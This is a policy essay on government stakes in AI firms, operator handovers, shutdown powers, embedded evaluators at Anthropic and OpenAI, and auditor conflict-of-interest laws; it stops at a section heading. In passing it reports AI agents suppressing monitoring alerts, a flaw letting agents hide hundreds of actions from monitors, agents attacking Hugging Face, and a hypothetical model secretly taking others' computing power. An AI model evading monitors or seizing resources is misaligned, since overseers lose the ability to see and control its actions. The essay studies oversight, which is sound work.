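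Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would give the government partial control of AI companies. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, equal to half the equity of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reports that the government would have voting shares and equal representation on each board. With half the seats, it could presumably block a reckless release, but it would need another vote to impose a decision of its own. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*, Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down.

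The bill has "virtually no chance" of passing Congress, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Chalfant (2026), in *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*, found opposition to the idea in both parties. President Trump has said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His template is the government's 9.9% share of the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat, so a similar deal would give officials little say over how an AI model is run.

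The state can also gain influence without buying shares. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to change Anthropic's terms of service. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. These powers affect who may use a model and for what, but they do not supply another operator to run it.

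Adam Thierer objects to the whole approach, arguing in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, claims that OpenAI and Anthropic began to favour government intervention to shift their legal liabilities. Karp offers no proof of this motive, but a regulator should still make sure that a failing developer cannot use a takeover to escape its debts.

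Public ownership makes most sense when a developer has competent staff and its owners push them into taking risks.

### The objection that nobody else could do better

The main objection to a handover is that if a model's developer cannot run it safely, nobody can. The developer trained the model and has studied it longer than anyone else. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts that leading developers often know more than their customers about how to test a model, how it was trained and which signs warn of catastrophe.

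But a developer can understand its model and still run it badly, for example by leaving alarms unanswered. The objection holds only for dangers that come from the model, so a regulator has to estimate how much of the risk comes from the model rather than its operator.

A simple sum can show why this matters:

yearly accident risk = risk from the model + risk from the operator + handover risk (first year only)

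The figures here are invented for illustration.

| Who runs the model | Model | Operator | Handover | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1% | 4% | None | 5% |
| New operator, first year | 1% | 1.5% | 1% | 3.5% |
| New operator, later years | 1% | 1.5% | None | 2.5% |

In this example the handover is worthwhile even in its first year. But if the public will tolerate a risk of no more than 2% a year, neither organisation meets that limit and the system should stop. The new operator would have to reduce its own share of the risk to 1% to meet the limit in later years. In the first year even a perfect operator would only just meet it, because the model and the handover together account for 2%.

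Suppose instead that the developer's 5% consists of 4% from the model and 1% from the developer's own mistakes. An operator half as likely to make mistakes would face a total of 5.5% in the first year and 4.5% after that. In this case the objection is correct, and changing the operator achieves almost nothing. Nobody could tell this case from the first by the accident record alone, because the developer's total is 5% in both.

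By the same calculation, a handover may come too late to be useful. In the first example, the new operator reduces risk by 2.5 percentage points a year. If all the handover risk falls in the first few days, the operator takes nearly five months to offset it. Schneier and Sanders point out that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. Transferring responsibility for all of a developer's models may therefore be better than transferring one at a time, although each new model would add some handover risk.

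Nobody has measured these risks for a real AI model, and they are not fully separate, because the same model could be more dangerous under a new operator that missed a warning sign the developer would have recognised. Repairs are another difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues note that fixing the cause of an incident may require changes to the model and extensive testing. Often only the developer could make those changes, so the new operator might have to hire the organisation it had replaced.

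### Shutdown, restricted access and rollback

A regulator has faster options than a handover. The speeds in this table are rough estimates for cases where the developer has already prepared the necessary tools.

| Measure | Likely speed | What customers lose | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Minutes or hours | Some users or functions | Harm from uses that remain allowed |
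| Rollback to an older model | Hours or days | Newer abilities | Faults that both models share |
| Shutdown | Minutes or hours | The whole service | Copies that somebody else controls |
| Handover | Weeks or months | Little, if it goes well | Dangers in the model itself |

Restricting access does the least damage when the problem is narrow. In a hypothetical case that O'Brien and colleagues describe, people use a model's agents to commit political sabotage and steal trade secrets. The company limits how many requests most customers can make, but exempts emergency services and energy companies that it approved in advance. In another case, attackers get past the model's filters. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected, then cuts everyone off because the attackers could break into those accounts.

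Rollback takes longer if nobody has checked the older model. In a third case, a model secretly takes computing power from its other users, and its developer refuses to bring back earlier versions until it has tested them for the same behaviour. Even a safe older model can cause problems if, for example, it can process less text at once, because longer requests that used to work will fail.

Shutdown is the right choice when the danger is severe and nobody understands it. It was easy in the early cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. A model that hospitals and power companies use every day is much harder to switch off, and the developer may have vast computing bills to pay while it is off.

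These measures can also allow time for a handover. A regulator might restrict a model immediately, move essential customers to an older one, and then decide whether another operator could run the newer model safely. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide for the quick measures but not for a new operator. If nobody could bring the risk below the limit, the shutdown would become permanent.

All of this depends on someone being able to withdraw the model. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should keep control of access. They also argued that developers should require any partner that holds the weights to obey the developer's decisions to restrict or withdraw a model. On its face, this is an argument against giving the weights to anyone else.

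By their reasoning, though, an outside operator could hold this control, since they say that "developers or other upstream parties" must hold it. They also list reasons a developer might hesitate to withdraw its own model, including lost revenue and customers leaving for a less cautious competitor. An operator whose income did not depend on the model staying online would have less reason to hesitate.

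A handover could leave two organisations with working copies of the model, and neither able to stop the other's. If the developer keeps a copy for repairs, the order should bar the developer from using it to serve customers and give the operator the power to cut it off. The operator's copy needs a similar control, such as an agreement that the cloud company will disconnect it if the regulator orders this.

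## Supervisors placed inside the developer

A regulator that does not want to move a model can leave the developer in charge and put outsiders inside the company to watch it. The weights stay where they are, customers notice no change, and the engineers who know the model's faults keep working on it. But the developer still makes every decision unless the outsiders have the power to overrule it.

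AI companies began to accept outside supervisors in 2026, under agreements they negotiated themselves. A California gas and electricity company had earlier spent five years under court supervision, and its record from that time shows how much can still go wrong.

### Four tests of supervision

Companies use "embedded" to describe widely different arrangements. Four tests help distinguish a supervisor from an assessor who works on site.

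An outside supervisor needs continuous access because a fault can appear on any day. A team visiting for a week can study records of a past incident, but a supervisor has to see alarms as they happen.

The supervisor also needs to talk freely to staff, who often know about a problem before anyone records it. An outsider who reads only approved documents might never find out that managers had started a test despite a reported leak, but one who eats lunch with the engineers would probably hear about it. This works only if the engineers can talk without asking permission or fearing for their jobs.

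A supervisor's warning is harder to ignore if the supervisor has the right to publish it. Some redaction is reasonable, since a list of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker. It matters who decides what to remove, and whether the supervisor can tell readers that something is missing.

Finally, the outsider must be able to halt the system or call in someone who can. Supervisors in other industries often cannot halt operations themselves. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at reactors to watch the plant every day, but the agency issues the orders.

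### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people. A federal jury convicted the company in 2016 of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation. In January 2017 the court put PG&E on probation for five years, the longest term the law allows, and ordered it to accept an independent monitor.

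The monitor was Mark Filip, a former deputy attorney general of the United States. His team inspected PG&E's work, questioned its staff and reported to the court and federal prosecutors, while PG&E continued to run its own network.

The monitor at first worked mainly on gas safety, because a gas explosion had led to PG&E's conviction. His work grew to include wildfires after PG&E's power lines started a series of fires north of San Francisco in October 2017. In November 2018, a worn part on a PG&E transmission line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

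In his final report in January 2022, Judge William Alsup, who oversaw most of the probation, called PG&E "a continuing menace to California". He wrote that the company had started at least 31 wildfires during the five years of probation, which killed 113 people and burned almost 24,000 buildings.

These figures do not prove that the monitor was useless, because drought had dried out the forests, PG&E had neglected some lines for decades, and nobody knows how many fires the inspections prevented. The monitor's inspectors checked tree clearing on the ground and found dangerous trees that PG&E's contractors had missed, so the court did not have to rely on the company's account. But the monitor had been hired to watch pipelines, so it was badly placed to prevent the fires of 2017.

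A judge's backing helped the monitor less than one might expect. In January 2019 Judge Alsup proposed making PG&E inspect its entire grid and, in high winds, cut the power to any line it had not shown to be safe. PG&E answered that this could cost as much as $150 billion. Alsup settled for milder conditions, mainly about clearing trees. He had the authority to impose stricter ones, but cutting power to a line also cuts it to the homes and hospitals it serves.

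The state tried to add steps between a warning and a shutdown. In May 2020 the California Public Utilities Commission approved PG&E's plan to leave bankruptcy, on condition that the company accept an independent safety monitor once the court's monitor left. The consulting firm Filsinger Energy Partners became the independent monitor in 2022. It inspects and reports but cannot give PG&E orders.

The same decision set up a six-step process for poor safety performance. It starts with extra reporting and can lead to a chief restructuring officer, a court-appointed receiver and a review of PG&E's licence. The commission placed PG&E in the first step in 2021, after finding that it had done too little tree clearing on its riskiest lines. A monitor's findings can therefore start a process that ends with a new operator, although PG&E has never come near the later steps.

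### What outsiders could do before the pledges

Until September 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models that AI companies had already finished. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm a company's claims about its safeguards or add evidence for them.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it could question the model and read its raw reasoning through an online interface. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it posted, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post.

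Anthropic had a similar power over a METR review of one section of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments did not change their conclusions. The possibility of a veto may still make reviewers write more cautiously.

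Outsiders worked on OpenAI's premises in two projects that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had escorts, and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed on the premises.

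The two evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, but a supervisor who stayed on could have.

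The other project was the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

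A rough calculation shows why they needed the help. According to METR's August report, OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at one minute each would take almost 1,200 hours, while three people working eight-hour days for six days have 144 hours.

More time would have helped but would not have solved the problem. A team of six, the size of the groups METR and Apollo Research later agreed to embed, would need about five weeks to read those messages, but the attack was over in two and a half days. Supervisors of AI agents will have to rely on automated tools, ideally ones the developer and its models cannot alter.

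### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match the commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access".

That phrase is vague, because a salesperson and a security engineer are both employees but can see very different things. The pledge also barely addresses publishing, and ordinary employees usually need permission to publish anything about their work.

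On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to Anthropic's summary in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker than Altman's, because a company could hire an auditor without giving it access close to an employee's. The Accord is also voluntary, so breaking it carries no legal penalty.

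When negotiating terms with the evaluators, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters reporting carried in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The companies feared that the findings could leak trade secrets. That fear is hard to dismiss, because details of how a company trains its models may be both commercially valuable and essential to judging the risk.

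### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It also reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend.

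Customer data, legally privileged documents and details of the models' architecture remain off limits. Withholding the architecture could become a problem if Anthropic changed it, because an evaluator would probably need to know something about the new design to tell whether it made a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than the ones METR's staff agreed to for the review of the August risk report, before the new arrangement began.

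Only METR has this much access. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

- those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish;
- those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public;
- those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and an employee's access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Accenture, which Anthropic had earlier named as its first embedded evaluator, is working with Anthropic through an AI business called Faculty. CNA reports that Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The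 title of embedded evaluator therefore does not guarantee the access people associate with it.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair in that METR also has a desk inside the company and access to its documents. But a bank examiner is not chosen by the bank and works for an authority that can order it to change, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Still, METR has little to lose financially if the invitation ends. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models.

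### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. The assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

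The newsletter thezvi, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Size or length | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers without safeguards detecting it | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a broader look at monitoring may follow | Findings, after any redactions |
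| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, then about eight more in early 2027 | Findings, but not about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Lessons from the work as it proceeds |

#### What each assessor is looking for

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One report will cover the claim about training, and a second will cover the other three.

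The claim about internal use already looks doubtful, because agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Apollo will have to decide whether the agents were attempting subversion or finishing a task clumsily.

METR will study a single run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, test checkpoints, and read records of the model's attempts and the alarms they triggered. METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". PG&E's monitor started with gas pipelines while the next disaster was developing on the power lines. An assessor confined to one training run could similarly miss trouble elsewhere in the company.

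Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good, which is useful because a model can pass a weak test and still be dangerous. But six weeks is a short time, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers some of the systems that matter most, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

Goodfire's researchers will look inside models to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi likens the job to contract work, which seems right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping to debug a training run does not amount to supervising OpenAI.

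According to the newsletter, none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A bank examiner or nuclear inspector would spend much of the day on that kind of checking.

#### Access to staff

OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo's team may talk to. If someone not on the list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Transluce can speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

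OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But the employees with the most important information may want to talk without the company knowing.

Recent dismissals make that less likely. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during a safety collaboration with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI employees now have a reason to be careful about talking to Apollo, whether or not the dismissals were fair.

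#### Publication and redaction

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

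A stricter rule covers conversations with employees. Apollo cannot publish anything it learned from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alarm. If no record of the alarm exists, OpenAI can keep the allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and how this limited its conclusions, but readers might not learn what the engineer alleged.

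An assessor should not report office gossip as fact, which is a reason for such a rule. But most auditors and journalists avoid doing so by checking what they hear and saying how sure they are, without asking the organisation they are examining to certify the embarrassing parts.

### The terms METR asked for

METR published the terms it favoured on 14 October, a month before OpenAI's announcement. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and that the public be told of any redactions or limits on access. It also wanted outsiders who run experiments on unreleased models to have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones. That would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

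This wording is more useful than "employee-like access" because it names the kind of employee. It also lets a reader check a company's compliance by comparing an assessor's access with that of staff doing similar research.

| METR's proposal | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Private staff interviews | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from set exclusions | Pre-approved staff for Apollo and Transluce |
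| Prompt publication | No veto | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Openness about redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| The code and tools of a comparable employee | Tools on a par with the risk teams', but no details of model architecture | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assessment needs |

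Anthropic comes fairly close to what METR asked for, but OpenAI does not, and Altman's September promise makes the gap look worse. Korbak called that promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had publicly promised far more. Both men have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their criticism.

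OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were already getting deep access to some of the most sensitive models and tools its researchers use.

The lack of an industry standard is a fair reason to start with pilots and to expect mistakes. But Altman did not need a standard to know whether an employee can read Slack, and the lack of one does not explain why OpenAI chose much narrower terms than its rival's, which had been public for a month.

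OpenAI's better argument is the risk of leaks. AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to competitors, and METR now has people working with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Keeping devices on the premises, as in the summer pilot, protects against file theft. Restricting conversations also protects some secrets, but it limits what an assessor can learn about the company's mistakes.

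Narrow scopes have advantages too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published nearly seven weeks before the agreement, recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by a developer. Evaluators can find a specific claim to be false, whereas six people told only to look around might produce just a vague impression. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation who criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow, still thought the collaborations reasonable as a first step. A narrow scope may be enough for an assessor, but a supervisor also has to cover things that nobody thought to make a claim about.

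### Who could stop a system

None of the AI arrangements announced in 2026 is known to let an outsider halt a model. METR at Anthropic does well on access, staff and publication, but if it saw a dangerous training run, it could only warn the company and write about it. OpenAI's four assessors have less access than METR and no more power. The White House Accord does not change this, because the companies face no legal penalty for ignoring an auditor.

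Publication can put pressure on a company, but only slowly. A report published after a four-month assessment cannot interrupt an attack that lasts less than three days. Even a warning METR published the same evening would work only if the company's managers, customers or investors acted on it. Apollo concedes in its principles that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

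PG&E's monitors had no power to halt operations either, but one reported to a judge and the other works for a commission that can start the process of replacing the company's management. An AI assessor could similarly try reporting to the US Commerce Department, which used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models offline. But export controls were not designed for this purpose, and an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement would want a clear right to contact the department.

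The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both turn that right into a duty. Anthropic could write a duty to notify the government into its agreement with METR now, without waiting for Congress, and OpenAI could do the same with its four assessors.

Giving assessors the power to halt a system themselves is harder to justify. They may misread what they see, particularly if they depend on AI agents to summarise it, and a mistaken order could waste weeks of expensive training. But stopping a system requires less knowledge than repairing it. Assessors could have a limited power, like that of Germany's technical supervisors for driverless vehicles, to pause a test or a training run for a day or two while a regulator reviewed the evidence. No customer would lose service, so the pause would be far easier to order than the power cuts that Judge Alsup considered but did not order.

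## Who may serve, who pays, and the conflicts of interest that follow

An outside operator or supervisor must be able to do the job and have no strong reason to do it badly. Few organisations meet both conditions for frontier AI, because most people who understand the models work for the companies that build them or for small bodies that depend on those companies for access.

In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on who may verify or audit AI developers. Neither state set criteria for organisations that would run a developer's model, so a regulator would have to borrow them from other industries.

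### What a regulator would check

An AI regulator could start with the tests of competence and finances that Britain sets for driverless services and the United States sets for nuclear reactors. It would also have to check that the operator is independent of the developer and has good security, since it may hold the model's weights.

An operator needs to be able to keep a large service running, while a supervisor needs to be able to recognise dangerous behaviour that the developer's staff may have missed. A regulator could test a would-be supervisor by giving it the records of a past incident, without the outcome, and seeing whether it raised the alarm.

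An operator needs more money in reserve than a supervisor does, because it may owe months of computing bills before customers pay it. A supervisor needs enough to survive if the developer stops paying during a dispute.

The obvious candidates each have at least one serious weakness.

| Candidate | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AI developer | Already runs frontier models | Sells competing models |
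| Cloud company | Has the computers and the security staff | May own shares in the developer or sell it computing |
| Nonprofit assessor | Knows how models misbehave | Small, and has never served customers on this scale |
| Consulting firm | Can assemble a large team quickly | Little experience with frontier models, and wants other work from the same clients |
| Government agency | Does not depend on the developer for income | Short of specialists and computers |

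The cloud companies that look like the best operators have financial stakes in AI developers. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Google also develops its own frontier models.

Supervisors are scarce too. Staffing one desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. The six METR staff working inside Anthropic could cover one desk, with almost no time left to investigate anything. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI took six people four months, or roughly 4,000 hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent almost six times as many hours on the restart of a single small reactor at Fort Calhoun.

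The assessors differ in their funding as well as their work. METR relies mainly on donations, and announced in 2024 that it would receive about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. Goodfire is a start-up that raised $50 million from investors in April 2025. A regulator that required every leading developer to have a continuous supervisor would have to wait for these organisations to grow or pay for their growth.

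### What California and Illinois require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a class of state-designated assessors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Illinois had enacted its own law, SB 315, in July.

| Law | Whom it covers | Must a developer hire one? | Rule on fees | Main date |
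|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Verifiers that the state designates | No | Market rates, never tied to the result | State publishes its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | No | Reasonable pay is allowed | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors of large frontier developers | Yes, every year | Never tied to the result | First audits from 1 January 2028 |

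#### SB 813

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must consider at least four things before it designates a verifier: whether the organisation can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable measurements, whether it has enough technical experts, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free of the assessed company's control. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending a verifier, for reasons including misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

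An earlier version of the law would have set up a new commission to publish minimum standards for AI systems and stricter ones for advanced safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law concentrates on the verifiers' qualifications and requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they will help decide who may examine their employers.

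#### AB 1405

Registration under AB 1405 is closer to joining a directory than passing an examination. An auditor supplies its contact details, certifications and methods and pays a fee, and the state publishes a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The stricter rules apply to each audit. As set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not:

- take an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
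- evaluate a system or control that it designed, built or operated for the client;
- assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had an important role at the client in the work under audit.

The second rule would stop an external operator from auditing the system it runs. It could also affect Goodfire, whose researchers are helping OpenAI debug its training. If they materially helped design a safeguard, Goodfire could not later audit it.

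The legislature weakened one protection before passing the bill. An earlier draft banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply to the client as soon as the audit ends.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards. This lets large accounting firms enter the market quickly, though the law still requires them to meet the profession's competence standards.

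#### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo a third-party audit. In July, DLA Piper (2026) called the state's Act the only American AI law to require one. The auditor must check the developer's compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting the right experts, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

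The Illinois bill, as passed by the state Senate, bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. A developer that skips its audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalty section does not mention auditors, so it would not punish an auditor that softened its findings.

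The two states' rules could also conflict. California requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, but Illinois's Senate text lets a developer forbid its auditor from copying or removing material. If one audit served both states, the evidence might have to stay on the developer's premises, under the developer's control.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

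Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a fuller version of this approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their plan, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government revokes the licences of those that miss its targets.

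Private bodies can pay specialists more than a civil service can, and can change a testing method without waiting for a legislature. They can also start work when a government has not acted. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in a California State Senate press release that his state was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

But SB 813 lets developers in California decline to hire a verifier, while Hadfield and Clark's market depends on compelling developers to hire one. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the law as possibly the first state framework designed to support a group of independent evaluators. Supporting such a group is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but the careful companies will probably volunteer first.

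DLA Piper reports that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would require large developers to retain verifiers licensed and overseen by the federal government.

Even if developers were required to use a licensed verifier, they would still be the verifiers' customers. A developer could pick the most lenient verifier, and the others might relax their standards to compete. The government could catch this only by checking the verifiers' work, which requires the same kind of experts it could not hire. It would need far fewer of them, though, because it could check a sample instead of doing every assessment.

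### How the conflicts have worked in practice

#### The supervised company chooses and pays

In April 2011, American bank regulators ordered 14 mortgage companies to have independent consultants review foreclosures from the previous two years. The consultants were to find borrowers whom the companies' errors had harmed. Each company chose and paid its own consultant, and the regulators approved the choice.

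By January 2013 the consultants had earned close to $2 billion, and no borrower had received compensation through the programme, the Independent Foreclosure Review. The regulators ended most of the reviews and instead negotiated a settlement, without first establishing how much each borrower had lost. The settlement provided about $3.6 billion in cash for more than 4 million borrowers. The consultants had earned more than half as much as the borrowers received.

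The conflict of interest was one of several problems with the reviews. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the regulators' broad guidance and their limited checks on whether the consultants were working consistently. But when the regulators abandoned the reviews, critics had good reason to doubt the findings, because the mortgage companies had hired the consultants.

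#### The supervisor wants more work

Even a consultant who writes an honest report can worry about winning the next contract. New York's Department of Financial Services reached settlements with three firms over reports banks had commissioned related to money laundering and sanctions.

| Firm | Bank | What the department objected to | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte (2013) | Standard Chartered | Removed a recommendation at the bank's request and passed on confidential information about other banks | $10 million and a one-year suspension |
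| PwC (2014) | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ | Weakened warnings in a report under pressure from the bank | $25 million and a two-year suspension |
| Promontory (2015) | Standard Chartered | Lacked independent judgment in some of its work | $15 million and a six-month break from certain new work |

The suspensions covered consulting for financial institutions that the department regulated. They may have mattered more than the payments, because a large firm can absorb a $10 million fine, but its clients have to try a competitor while it is suspended.

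Reputation was not enough in these cases. All three firms had well-known names to protect, but changing a few paragraphs for a client still seemed worth the risk. The cases involved the firms' consulting businesses, so they do not show that the rules for licensed auditors fail.

#### The operator buys from its own employer

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, had shut all five of its licensed reactors by the end of 1985 because of safety problems. In January 1986 it brought in Steven White, a retired admiral, to run its nuclear programme. Federal pay limits kept TVA from offering him a competitive salary, so it contracted for his services through the engineering company Stone and Webster.

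Stone and Webster, the company that supplied White to TVA, also sold engineering services to the programme he ran, and federal ethics officials questioned the arrangement. Even if White chose Stone and Webster because it was the best contractor available, TVA would have had difficulty proving it.

A cloud company that took over an AI model would face the same problem, because it would both decide how much computing the service needed and sell it that computing. The regulator could set a price in advance or have someone else approve the purchases.

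#### The only competent operator is a rival

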